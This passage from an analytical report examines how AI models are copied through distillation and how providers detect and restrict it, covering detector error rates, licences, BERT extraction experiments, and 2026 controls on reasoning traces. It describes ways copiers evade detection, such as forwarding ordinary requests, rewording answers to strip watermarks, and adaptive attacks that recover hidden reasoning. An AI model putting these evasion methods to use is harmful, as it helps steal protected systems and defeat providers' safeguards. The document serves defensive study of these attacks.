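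Repeated testing makes the problem worse. If the provider checks every account once a week and each check has a 0.1 percent chance of wrongly flagging an honest customer, that customer has about a 5 percent chance of at least one false flag in a year. Across the service, roughly half a million honest accounts would be flagged. This assumes that errors fall at random, but in practice they would probably fall repeatedly on the same unusual customers, such as research groups, test laboratories and companies with large automated jobs. Fewer customers would then be wrongly flagged, but they would include some of the provider's largest.

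Raising the detection threshold reduces false positives but lets more copiers through. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda et al. derive upper bounds on how much a broad class of detectors that remember past queries can catch at a given false-positive rate. Their bounds concern repeated-query attacks in general, not extraction in particular, so they don't give a figure for a language-model service. In Liu and colleagues' test on five pairings, lowering the threshold from the 95th to the 90th percentile raised detection from 74.4 to 83.6 percent of windows with 5 percent extraction, and raised the false-positive rate from zero to 1.6 percent.

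A provider can often gain more by adding a different kind of evidence. Suppose it checks the 18,990 flagged accounts for suspicious payment links, and this check flags 80 percent of the copier's accounts but only 1 percent of the honest ones. That would leave 7,200 correct flags and about 100 wrong ones, so nearly 99 percent would be right. However, 2,800 of the copier's accounts would now escape, compared with 1,000 before. The two checks must also make different mistakes, and both could flag an honest company whose staff share a card and run bulk jobs.

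With 47 percent of flags correct, automatic bans would cut off more honest customers than copiers. Human review avoids many of these mistakes, but at 15 minutes per account, 18,990 flags would take about 4,750 hours, and the copier keeps collecting answers until someone reaches its accounts. A temporary limit on flagged accounts is a reasonable compromise. It slows the copier during the review, and an honest customer who runs into it can complain. The provider can then reserve bans for cases where several kinds of evidence indicate copying, or where it has checked the flags carefully enough to know how often they are right.

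The agencies want the provider not to disclose when it alters a suspected distiller's answers, because a copier who learned of the change could work around it. CyberInsider reports that the provider could give less detailed reasoning or use a less capable model, and that the agencies would reserve such changes for cases of high confidence. The agencies would want legitimate researchers to be told about them.

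The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that when a provider secretly downgrades suspicious accounts, every false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and can't tell. The secrecy also hurts the provider. People complain when they lose an account, and their complaints reveal some of the detector's mistakes, but nobody appeals a downgrade they can't see. The provider therefore needs another way to measure its errors, such as regularly reviewing a random sample of downgraded accounts.

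### A limit in principle

Better statistics may still miss some extraction. In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer (2022) analysed what he calls observational defences, which try to detect extraction from the distribution of a client's queries. PRADA and the window detector are both observational defences. He defines a defence as complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and as sound if it catches copiers and prevents them from reverse engineering the model.

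A defence that is both would give real security if it forced everyone to send queries that look like honest ones, and if nobody could efficiently learn the model from such queries alone. The copier would then have to choose between detectable queries and queries that reveal too little about the model to copy it. The argument relies on hardness assumptions from the theory of PAC learning, which studies when a learner can find an approximately correct rule from random examples.

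Karchmer's main result is a proof that, for models that a decision tree of moderate size can represent, no efficient observational defence can be sound if it meets even a basic form of completeness. The proof assumes that a problem called learning parity with noise is hard. The problem is to recover a secret string of bits from many statements about whether certain bits add up to an odd or even number, when a random share of the statements are false. Without the false statements, this would be simple algebra, much like solving for the weights of a loan model, but cryptographers know of no efficient method that works with them. Karchmer assumes that even algorithms with considerably more time than usual would fail.

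Under that assumption, a copier can learn the model from some sets of queries that no efficient test of their distribution can distinguish from honest ones. More data or a better embedding wouldn't help, because the provider would have to solve the underlying problem to tell them apart.

The theorem covers decision trees, which are far simpler than language models, so it doesn't show that people copying those models have such queries. It also establishes only that hard cases exist, not that real campaigns use them, and the published campaigns didn't need anything so refined. The proof assumes that the defender sees only queries, but a real copier also has to open accounts, pay for them, connect from somewhere and send requests at particular times. Even if the queries were ordinary, the provider might notice that 300 accounts used related cards. This evidence isn't guaranteed either, since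 a copier who buys access through a reseller with many genuine customers leaves fewer such traces.

Language models also face a simpler version of the problem that involves no cryptography. Forwarded customer requests, like those in the Moonshot case, are ordinary requests. If their distribution exactly matches that of honest traffic, any test of their content will flag the copier only as often as it flags honest users. A test with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would flag 0.1 percent of the copier's windows. The provider can then detect the copying only through accounts, payments and routes.

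### What a provider may keep

Most of these methods depend on records that customers may not want the provider to hold. Queries can contain medical details, legal advice or information about unreleased products. Liu and colleagues warn that traffic monitoring raises privacy concerns unless the provider limits what data it collects, who can see the data and how long it keeps them. Their detector reduces these concerns a little because it needs only the queries, not the answers. A provider could also store the embeddings and delete the text, but embeddings are still sensitive because they reflect what the customer wrote about.

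Short retention periods make slow extraction campaigns harder to detect. If a provider deletes its logs after a week, an account that sends six queries a day never has more than 42 on file. Longer retention would help the provider find such an account, but it would also expose every other customer's queries to a leak or a court order for longer. A provider can reduce this conflict by keeping payment details and daily query counts longer than prompts, since they are less revealing and the provider may need some of them for billing anyway.

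Under a zero data retention contract, the provider doesn't store queries. It can still check each request as it passes through and, if the contract allows, keep counts, times and payment records. In principle, it could also update a running summary of an account's query embeddings and discard each query immediately, though some customers would regard the summary as retained data. But if it discovers a new extraction pattern in September, it can't search July's queries for earlier examples, and it can't reread the prompts of a wrongly flagged account to clear the customer.

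A provider can therefore ask more of the customers it offers these contracts to, such as proof of identity, a named person responsible for the account, and agreed limits on query volume. A hospital can usually meet these conditions without revealing patient records. A reseller can meet them too, unless the contract also requires it to identify its own customers.

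## Closed, partner-hosted and open-weight models compared

A developer can limit queries, hide outputs and monitor traffic only if it runs the model itself or has some influence over the host. The table compares five ways of supplying a model. Contracts vary, so the entries describe typical arrangements.

| Form of deployment | Who controls access | What the developer can withhold | Who sees the traffic | Can the developer revoke access? |
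|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, developer's own API | The developer | Everything except the text that customers pay for | The developer | Yes, account by account |
| Closed model, partner's cloud | The cloud platform, under its contract with the developer | The same, if the platform applies the developer's settings | The platform, and sometimes the developer | Usually only through the platform |
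| Closed model, selected customers | The developer, which approves each customer | The same, with different settings for each customer | The developer | Yes, and a banned customer can't easily return |
| Weights on a customer's premises or device | The developer chooses who gets a copy, and the customer chooses who uses it | Only what the software can keep from the machine's owner | The customer | Partly: a licence key can expire, but someone may have copied the files |
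| Published weights | Nobody | Nothing | Whoever runs the copy | No |

Many developers supply the same model in more than one form. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), copiers use central systems that choose between APIs, cloud platforms and aggregators based on availability and quota. Their traffic will therefore tend to move to whichever route has the loosest limits.

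### Closed models on a partner's cloud

CNAS sorts the evidence of copying into four kinds: what the prompts ask for, who sends them, where they come from and how the sender behaves over time. A developer sees nearly all of this evidence on its own API. But when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the request goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or none of this evidence. Amazon promises customers that it doesn't share their inputs or the model's outputs with the model's developer. A bank may choose Bedrock for that reason, but the promise also prevents the developer from running its own detector on the traffic.

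This can greatly affect how many answers a copier gets. Suppose the invented copier from the start of this report splits its 40,000 daily queries equally between the developer's API and a partner's cloud. The developer blocks its half on day 10, but the partner doesn't notice until day 30. By then the copier has 200,000 answers from the API and 600,000 from the cloud, a total of 800,000, which is well above the 500,000 it needs. If both companies had acted on day 10, it would have had 400,000.

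A cloud platform has the data to identify who is copying a model, but it has less incentive to look than the model's developer. CNAS points out that platforms benefit from offering many leading models and don't depend on any one of them staying ahead. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also host open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. Contracts can leave unclear whether the platform or the developer is responsible for stopping an extraction campaign, and a platform's security, trust and commercial teams may each hold part of the evidence.

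The developer could give the platform its detector and ask only for the alerts, so that no customer's text leaves the platform. CNAS suggests that companies could also exchange hashes, short codes computed from each prompt. If the same code turned up at both companies, they would know both had received the same prompt, without either showing the other its text. An ordinary hash changes completely when one word changes, so it would find repeated prompts but not variations on a template. Matching variations requires hashes that give similar texts similar codes, which reveal more about what customers wrote.

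American companies are also unsure what they may share. The federal Stored Communications Act restricts providers from disclosing customers' messages and records, but makes an exception when they need to protect their own rights or property. CNAS wants the US government to confirm that this exception covers account details, network origins and hashed prompts.

### Weights on a customer's machine

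Some customers want to run the model on their own hardware. A hospital may not want patient records to leave the building, and a phone app may have to work without a connection. The developer can encrypt the weights and ship them with software that returns only text. But the machine has to decrypt the weights to use them, so the protection works only if the machine's owner cannot access the decrypted weights.

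If the protection on an offline model fails, the customer has the model's files and doesn't need to extract anything. If it holds, the customer can still ask as many questions as the hardware can answer. A phone that writes ten tokens a second would produce 1,728 answers of 500 tokens in a day, enough for a set of 1,000 examples. It would need 34 days to produce 59,000 answers, though a server could produce them much faster. The software could count queries and report them, but many customers buy an offline model because they don't want it to report anything.

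Capable models can now run on phones. Simon Willison (2025), in *7 posts tagged “gpt-oss”*, links to a video of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b running entirely on an Android phone with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI had already published that model, so running it on a phone exposed nothing new. A developer that puts a private model on a phone should choose one whose extraction it could tolerate.

### Published weights

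In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers and 21 billion parameters, of which it uses 3.6 billion for each token. Anyone can download the weights, whereas Carlini and colleagues needed millions of queries just to find the width of a closed model.

Extracting an open-weight model would be pointless, because the copier would pay for queries to approximate a model it could download exactly. With the downloaded model, the copier can also read the hidden state at every layer, the score of every possible token and the full reasoning trace, which OpenAI left in so that researchers could look for signs of misbehaviour.

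Nobody has to approve or observe the queries either. OpenAI doesn't offer the gpt-oss models through its API, so its rate limits don't apply to them, and it doesn't receive the data people send to copies they run themselves. In the formula, only the copier's hardware limits r, and T has no limit.

Distillation is still useful here because a developer may want gpt-oss's skills in a smaller model or one with a different design. Having the weights makes this easier, because the developer can use the teacher to score every token the student writes. OpenAI's API no longer allows this for its closed models.

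Very large open-weight models are less private in practice. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and its files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Few organisations own enough hardware to run it. Everyone else can use a hosting company, which can see and limit their queries, but a customer who dislikes one host's rules can move to another, or rent machines and run its own copy.

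### What the licences allow

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can control the model only through its licence. Licences differ on whether people may use a model's outputs to train another one.

Both gpt-oss models are released under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the files, including commercially, and doesn't restrict what they do with the outputs. OpenAI's *Usage Policy* for gpt-oss-20b adds only that users must comply with applicable law. Interconnects' *gpt-oss*, an analysis published at the time of release, lists distillation into other reasoning models among the uses these terms allow.

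Meta chose the same licence in August 2026 for Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) explains that Meta distilled it from its larger model, Muse. Meta itself therefore chose which of Muse's skills to release.

Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) for Kimi K2 lets people use the model "without restriction". Moonshot's one addition, which Willison quotes, requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. The condition extends to derivative works, but it isn't clear whether a student model trained on Kimi K2's answers would count as one. Moonshot changed the licence for Kimi K3, so K2's terms may not carry over.

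The terms for Grok 2, an older xAI model, are stricter and contradict themselves. In its Community License Agreement, xAI (2025) forbids using the model's outputs to train or improve any general-purpose AI model, except when fine-tuning xAI's own. Two sections later, it says the agreement places no restrictions on any use of outputs. A court might decide that the specific ban outweighs the general permission, or it might hold the contradiction against xAI because xAI wrote both clauses.

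| Model | Licence | Training another model on its outputs | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Apache 2.0 and a short usage policy | Allowed | Comply with applicable law |
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | Allowed | Keep the licence notices when redistributing |
| Kimi K2 | Modified MIT | Allowed | Very large products must display the name |
| Grok 2 | xAI Community License, November 2025 | Forbidden for general-purpose models in one clause, unrestricted in another | Acceptable-use policy, "Powered by xAI" notice |

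xAI can also revoke its licence, which ends automatically if the user breaks it. The user must then delete every copy. But xAI can't see whether anyone has done so, and the Grok 2 download page counted 7,813 downloads in a single month. The licence gives xAI grounds to sue a company that admits to training on Grok 2's outputs, or leaves evidence of it. It does little against a company that keeps quiet.

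Licences mainly influence people who intend to follow them. OpenRouter, an aggregator, lets its customers restrict their requests to models whose developers permit distillation. This setting is useful to a company that wants to build a training set without breaking developers' terms, but CNAS objects that it is voluntary and won't stop a determined copier.

### The gpt-oss-20b question

The NSA, CISA and FBI include gpt-oss-20b in their list of American models that Moonshot distilled. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that Moonshot allegedly distilled 18 US models, including gpt-oss-20b. The agencies' list also has separate entries for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which are two names for the same Google model.

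The agencies describe the campaigns in general as unauthorised access that breaks the developers' terms of use. Downloading gpt-oss-20b doesn't fit that description, because OpenAI offers the file to everyone and doesn't forbid distillation. It also doesn't meet CNAS's definition of unauthorised access, which requires getting round a provider's technical, contractual, identity or geographic controls, or using false credentials.

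Moonshot could have used a hosted copy of the model. OpenAI's launch partners included Microsoft's Azure, Amazon's AWS and OpenRouter. Each host sets its own rules about who may open an account and from where, so someone who gave a false identity would have gained unauthorised access to the host's service. However, the same person could have lawfully produced the same outputs by running the model at home. Microsoft Azure's *gpt-oss-20b* (2025), the catalogue page for one hosted copy, advertises complete access to the model's reasoning.

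Moonshot would also have breached OpenAI's usage policy if it broke a law, but the agencies don't name any law that it broke in using this model.

The simplest explanation may be that the agencies listed every American model they found in Moonshot's training work, without asking how Moonshot got access to each. They introduce the list as the models Moonshot used to distil certain skills, and don't say there that every use was unauthorised. A small free model would be useful for routine jobs such as sorting data, even if Moonshot was also using other models.

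The week gpt-oss came out, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that it wasn't clear what the models would be used for other than distillation by Chinese companies. A commenter on the copy of his post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, doubted that Chinese companies would bother, since Alibaba's Qwen family already included an open model that did as well on the tests where gpt-oss-120b looked good. Neither treated such distillation as theft.

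The entry looks out of place under the US government's own distinction between legitimate and covert distillation, because a company has no need to be covert about using a model that its developer gives away. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, defended legitimate distillation and objected to "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" intended to steal proprietary technology.

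The other models on Moonshot's list are closed, so this entry doesn't weaken the case concerning them, but it does make the length of the list a poor measure of wrongdoing. The distinction also matters to developers elsewhere. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3, and CNAS cites this as a legitimate use.

### Private products built on public models

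Many commercial products fall between open and closed. A company downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on private data and sells access to the result through an API. Customers can't see the fine-tuned weights, but anyone trying to copy the product can download the same base model.

When a product is a fine-tuned open-weight model, the copier already has the public weights and only has to imitate the effect of the changes that fine-tuning made. Fine-tuning can also limit how the weights change. In one common method, the change to a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights (16.8 million numbers) is the matrix product of two smaller tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. The copier can't solve for these numbers directly, because their effect passes through many other layers before reaching the answer, but it has far less to learn than someone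 who starts from scratch.

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, measured how much this helps. They fine-tuned BERT-large, the bigger of Google's two public BERT models, on four language tasks, then tried to copy the resulting models knowing the task but using none of the training data. They sent the models either Wikipedia text or random strings of words, both adapted to the task. To make a question about a passage, for instance, they picked words from the passage, put a word such as "what" in front and added a question mark.

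| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Target's score | Copy trained on Wikipedia queries | Copy trained on random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 91.4 | 90.1 |
| How two sentences relate | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 77.8 | 76.3 |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 86.1 | 79.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1 | 66.8 | Training failed |

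The scores are percentages of correct answers, except on the task of finding an answer in a passage, where they measure how many words the given and correct answers share. On film reviews, a tenth of the Wikipedia queries, costing about $6, were enough to produce a copy that scored 89.6. Returning only labels made little difference on the three classification tasks.

A copy can learn to judge film reviews from random words because it starts as BERT, which already encodes what English words mean. It only has to learn what the target does with them. When people tried to answer some of the artificial questions about passages, they gave exactly the target's answer only 22 or 23 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for real questions. Shafran and colleagues, by contrast, found random images nearly useless for copying their photograph classifier.

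To test how much the starting point matters, Krishna and colleagues also trained two other models to find answers in passages. They used XLNet, a stronger public model than BERT, and QANet, which starts without language pretraining, though one version used ready-made numerical descriptions of individual words. The target was always BERT-large.

| Copier's starting model | Trained on the original data | Trained on Wikipedia queries and the target's answers | Loss |
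|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet-large | 92.8 | 89.2 | 3.6 |
| BERT-large | 90.6 | 86.1 | 4.5 |
| QANet with word descriptions | 79.6 | 58.9 | 20.7 |
| QANet without them | 70.6 | 54.0 | 16.6 |

QANet is much smaller than the other two models, which explains some of its low scores. But size isn't the whole explanation, because QANet did reasonably well with real questions and badly with artificial ones. Unlike the pretrained models, it mostly couldn't learn from poor queries.

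The copier didn't need to start from the same base model as the target. Starting from XLNet produced a better copy of a BERT-based target than starting from BERT did. On the sentence task, starting from BERT-large worked better than starting from the smaller BERT-base, even when the target was built on BERT-base. A company therefore gains little by hiding which base model it used. Its exposure also grows as stronger public models give copiers a better start.

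Later studies kept the same premise. In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021), the copier again starts from the public BERT and copies products that classify reviews, news and blog posts. In *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (2021), the copier can use a different design and different data from the target's. *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* also reports that the copy can help someone infer private information. The s1 result is consistent with this, though its student learned from a separate teacher rather than from a fine-tuned version of itself.

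### When the private part is hard to copy

The copies in the BERT experiments varied in quality. On yes-or-no questions, always giving the more common answer would have scored 62.1 percent, so a copy that scored 66.8 percent had learned little. A copy trained on 50 times as many queries, which cost about $516, scored 72.7 percent. Each answer gave only a yes or no on a fairly difficult judgment, and the target model was often wrong.

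Private facts are harder to copy than a way of judging. Suppose a manufacturer fine-tunes a public model on repair notes for 50,000 parts. If the notes have little in common, the copier must know that each part exists and ask about it. Starting from a fluent base model doesn't help the copier with this. Products that look up their facts in a private database are even harder to copy, because the database isn't in the weights and the copier gets only the records that its questions bring up.

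Unusual inputs, such as a factory's sensor readings, are a barrier here too. If a company has further trained its public base model for months, Δ may contain most of the product's value, and sharing θ saves the copier much less.

Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise artificial questions and sentence pairs, so that the API could return random answers and make such queries less useful for copying the model. The classifier was right about 99 percent of the time on queries like those it was trained on. They warn that this defence helps only where copiers can't easily collect real queries, and that copiers could search for artificial queries that the classifier accepts.

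The study also tested a watermark, in which the API gave deliberately wrong answers to 0.1 percent of queries and recorded them. After ordinary training on the sentence task, the copy repeated 52.8 percent of these wrong answers, compared with 2.8 percent for a copy made without the watermark. The company could use this to show that a rival's model was copied from its own, but only if it could query that model. A copier who expected a watermark could also weaken it. The method requires the company to answer the queries itself, so it doesn't work for weights that people run on their own machines.

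### Restricted release

A developer can also keep a model closed and sell it only to customers it has approved. This reduces N, the number of accounts a copier can run. It also makes detection errors easier to handle. With 50 customers and a detector that wrongly flags 0.3 percent of honest ones in each round of checks, the developer would expect about one false alarm every seven rounds. Staff could phone the customer to ask about the flagged activity, which nobody can do for thousands of flagged accounts.

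However, large approved customers often need large allowances, so r may rise as N falls. One dishonest customer would need 160 days to collect 800,000 answers at 5,000 queries a day, but only four days at 200,000 a day. An approved customer might also have a careless contractor or a stolen password, so the developer still has to watch the traffic.

The main example from 2026 is Anthropic's Claude Mythos. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, Anthropic made Mythos available only to participants in its Project Glasswing, while Fable brought some of the same capabilities to the public. CNAS worries in particular about rivals replicating Mythos's cyber skills, which is a reason to keep it off general sale.

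The NSA, CISA and FBI list Fable 5 among the models that Moonshot distilled, but they do not list Mythos. This is weak evidence that the restriction on Mythos worked, because Moonshot may not have tried to reach Mythos, or may have reached it without the agencies noticing. The restriction also protects only what the public model, Fable, lacks, because a copier can learn from Fable the skills it got from Mythos.

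Limiting access to chosen partners hurts everyone the developer turns away. A small company can't build on a model it can't buy, while its larger competitors may be able to. Outside researchers can't test the model, even though their work sometimes helps the developer directly. Carlini and colleagues, for example, found the leak in OpenAI's and Google's APIs through ordinary access. If only a few partners had been able to send queries, the leak might have lasted longer.

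Restricting access this tightly is impractical for most models, because a developer that sells to almost nobody can't recover what it spent on training. It makes more sense for a model with a dangerous skill that its public versions lack. The developer can still give some researchers access through named accounts with modest query limits. A few thousand queries are enough for many safety tests, but they would also be enough to copy a narrow skill. Developers also tend to favour researchers from institutions they already know when choosing whom to trust.

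## What happened when providers tightened access

Extraction should become harder when providers give less informative answers, set smaller allowances and detect copying faster. Anthropic and OpenAI both tried this in 2026. On 12 October, Anthropic reported that copiers were collecting 90 to 99 percent less of Claude's reasoning than before. On 20 November, OpenAI reported that attacks on its models' hidden reasoning, which had succeeded about half the time in one of its tests, now almost always failed. Both companies measured their own defences. Both also kept selling API access, so their results can't show what closing an API would achieve.

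### Anthropic's new controls

The new controls mainly protect reasoning traces. A model working on a long task needs its earlier reasoning at each new step. As Tom's Hardware explains, OpenAI avoids storing that reasoning by giving the customer's program an encrypted copy, which the program sends back with the next request. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning too. The customer holds the trace but can't read it. But in 2026, copiers got models to reveal some of these traces without breaking the encryption.

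KultureGeek's French news report, *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, describes most of Anthropic's changes. The Tribune reports that Anthropic also capped usage.

| Control | What changed | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed history | Customers can no longer alter certain earlier parts of a conversation | Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, for API accounts opened since 31 August |
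| No reading by older models | Older models with weaker protections can't read newer models' traces | Traces from recent models |
| One organisation per trace | Only the organisation that made the request can use the trace | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Two-stage classifier | Software blocks requests that try to draw out the full reasoning | Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, Fable 5 and 5.1 |
| Bans and usage caps | Anthropic removes or limits accounts that it links to campaigns | Tens of thousands of accounts banned |
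| Charges | Anthropic bills for some of the requests it blocks | Since 24 September |

A two-stage classifier typically runs a quick check on every request and a more careful one on those that look doubtful. If the quick check wrongly flagged 2 percent of honest requests, and the careful one cleared all but 4 percent of those, the system would wrongly block 0.08 percent of honest requests. These figures are invented. Anthropic says its real false-positive rate is below 0.1 percent. Internal and external teams tried to get past the classifier, and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses they found.

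Charging for blocked requests discourages repeated attempts, because a copier who pays nothing for a blocked request can keep rewording it until something works. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic charges only where it estimates the filter's error rate to be below 0.1 percent.

Anthropic also banned some accounts less than two hours after a campaign began, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. In the formula H = N × r × T, such a ban cuts T from days or weeks to hours. But at the peak rate Anthropic reported for Alibaba, nearly 3 million exchanges a day, a campaign could still collect almost 250,000 answers in two hours. These bans were among the fastest responses, and the average was presumably slower.

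### What the 90 to 99 percent measures

Anthropic says the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract is now "10 to 100 times lower", according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. This is the same claim as the percentages, since a tenfold fall is 90 percent and a hundredfold fall is 99 percent.

The two ends of that range would affect a copier very differently. The table assumes that the copier previously collected 100 million reasoning tokens a day, an invented rate, and that each answer contains 5,000 tokens. The dataset sizes come from s1, before and after its researchers chose the best examples, and from the reasoning part of DeepSeek's distillation set.

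| Answers with reasoning | Time needed before | After a tenfold fall | After a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 72 minutes | 12 hours | 5 days |
| 59,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
| 600,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |

Even a hundredfold fall would therefore let a copier collect a small, well-chosen dataset, but a tenfold fall might be enough to make a broad dataset useless, because the teacher model could be out of date before the copier finished collecting it.

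The count also depends on how much copying Anthropic can recognise. Suppose copiers once took 100 units of reasoning, all of which Anthropic detected, and now take 20, of which it detects 5. Anthropic would report a fall of 95 percent, when the true fall was 80 percent. There is no sign that this happened, but any provider that changes its defences may also change which copiers it notices.

The 95 percent fall counts only reasoning tokens. It leaves out ordinary answers, tool calls and grades, which a student model can also learn from. In OpenAI's own experiment, a student that saw only final answers, tool use and summaries still became fairly capable after some reinforcement learning. What copiers gain could therefore have fallen by much less than 95 percent.

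Anthropic introduced several controls within a few weeks, so the total doesn't show which ones worked. If most of the effect came from limiting how traces move, another provider could copy that design without imposing the charges on its customers. If most of it came from bans, the improvement might last only until the proxy networks built up new accounts.

KultureGeek points out that nobody has independently audited these results. Anthropic says the system is "roughly as robust" as the one that stops Claude from helping to build bioweapons, but acknowledges that it hasn't yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new defences. Clubic reports that Anthropic doesn't know how long they will last. The fall is large enough to suggest that access controls matter, though its size could change once copiers adapt.

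### OpenAI's attack tests

OpenAI had software attack its models and recorded how often the attacks recovered hidden reasoning, rather than counting what copiers took from its service. OKDiario reports that the attacks came from six attacker models and adapted to the system's responses. One test targeted reasoning from an earlier request, and the other reasoning from the current one. OpenAI reports the result for earlier requests, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* gives the results of both tests.

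| Reasoning under attack | Success against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards | Attempts per success (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | From about 2 to 500 |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | From about 4 to 111 |

The last column assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. A low success rate makes extraction more expensive if the provider charges for blocked requests, because the attacker also pays for failed attempts. If each attempt cost one cent, the change in the first row would raise the price of a stolen trace from about two cents to $5.

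GPT-6.2 ties each reasoning trace to the conversation that produced it. If someone rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that came after it. Older OpenAI models can no longer read the new traces. For the current request, OpenAI relies on training the model to refuse extraction attempts and on classifiers that check inputs and outputs. Current reasoning remained slightly easier to recover, possibly because the system can reject a trace that has been moved but still has to answer the customer while the model is reasoning.

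The comparison is between different models with different safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra may be better at refusing for reasons unrelated to the new API rules, so the figures can't show how much an older model would improve under the same rules. OpenAI says it is also applying some of the changes to GPT-6 Astra. Testing that model before and after the changes would separate the two effects.

A provider would also learn more from the success rate of the best attack than from the average across all attacks, because a copier can drop the methods that fail. If 99 methods always fail and one works a fifth of the time, the average is 0.2 percent, but a copier who finds the working method will use only that one. The unnamed lab that Anthropic caught testing over 12,000 requests kept the methods that had worked.

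Even a uniformly low success rate isn't enough on its own, since 3 million attempts a day at 0.9 percent would yield 27,000 traces. But that many failed attempts should be easy to notice, and each one gives the provider another chance to find the accounts behind it. OpenAI checks single requests and also looks for links between accounts, and it acts against the whole network once it confirms a violation.

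OpenAI's tests didn't involve real copiers, so the percentages don't measure how much reasoning anyone extracted from its public service. Anthropic's figure comes from real traffic but depends on what Anthropic recognised. The two companies' results complement each other, but comparing them wouldn't establish whose defences are better.

### Tests by outside researchers

The closest thing to outside confirmation comes from security researchers who recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in early July. Their paper, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, is dated 10 August 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that after the companies acknowledged the findings, the researchers were "unable to launch the same attacks". This supports the claim that the companies closed those particular routes. The evidence predates most of the controls described above and doesn't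 show whether a new attack would work.

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, the October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tests six extraction methods against ten published defences. Earlier studies had used different models, data and numbers of queries, so a defence could look strong simply because its developers had tested it against a weak attack. The benchmark keeps these conditions the same within each comparison.

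The copier sees only text, not token probabilities, the target's weights or the defence's settings. Four of the six extraction methods draw their questions from one shared collection, and the other two write their own. Some methods train the student to imitate the target's answers, while others compare those answers with the student's own attempts.

The ten defences have different aims, so the researchers judge each kind by a different measure.

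| Kind of defence | Number tested | What it does | How the benchmark judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query detection | 3 | Looks for extraction in incoming queries | How well it separates extraction from ordinary traffic |
| Anti-distillation | 3 | Changes answers to make them worse training material | How much less the student can do |
| Provenance | 3 | Hides a signal in answers that a student may inherit | Whether a detector finds the signal in the student |
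| Lineage verification | 1 | Questions a suspect model after training | How well it separates copies from unrelated models |

Only the first two kinds can limit what a copier gains. A hidden signal may help a company prove that someone copied its model, but only after the copy exists. Liu and colleagues therefore do not combine the results into a single score.

In the attack comparisons, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learns from a 70-billion-parameter one, and in the defence tests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learns from a 72-billion-parameter one. Most comparisons allow 1,000 queries. For four of the extraction methods, the researchers also train separate students with budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. They measure the student's ability, its agreement with the target and how much it repeats itself. These budgets help in judging Anthropic's claim, because a copier who once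 got 10,000 answers would get 1,000 after a tenfold fall and 100 after a hundredfold one.

Liu and colleagues found that defences worked better against some extraction methods than others. The methods also ranked differently depending on whether they were judged by the student model's capability or by its agreement with the target. A provider therefore can't assume that a defence tested against one method will work against the rest, and it should decide whether it is more concerned about a student gaining the target's capabilities or imitating it closely.

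The researchers then let copiers respond by rewording the protected answers before training on them. Rewording can weaken a hidden signal, but it can also reduce the student's ability and its agreement with the target. A copier who wants to hide where its data came from may therefore have to accept a worse model, which a developer with plenty of data might be willing to do.

The benchmark tests open-weight models, not Anthropic's or OpenAI's systems, and none of its ten defences uses account bans, payment records or identity checks. It supports the general point that defences can affect what a copier gets, but it can't confirm either company's percentages.

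### A defence that blocks nothing

In June 2026, Dai and Dong tested a gentler approach that never refuses or slows a query. Their system tries to make the copier waste its budget on a honeypot, a collection of facts that are true but nearly useless for the task.

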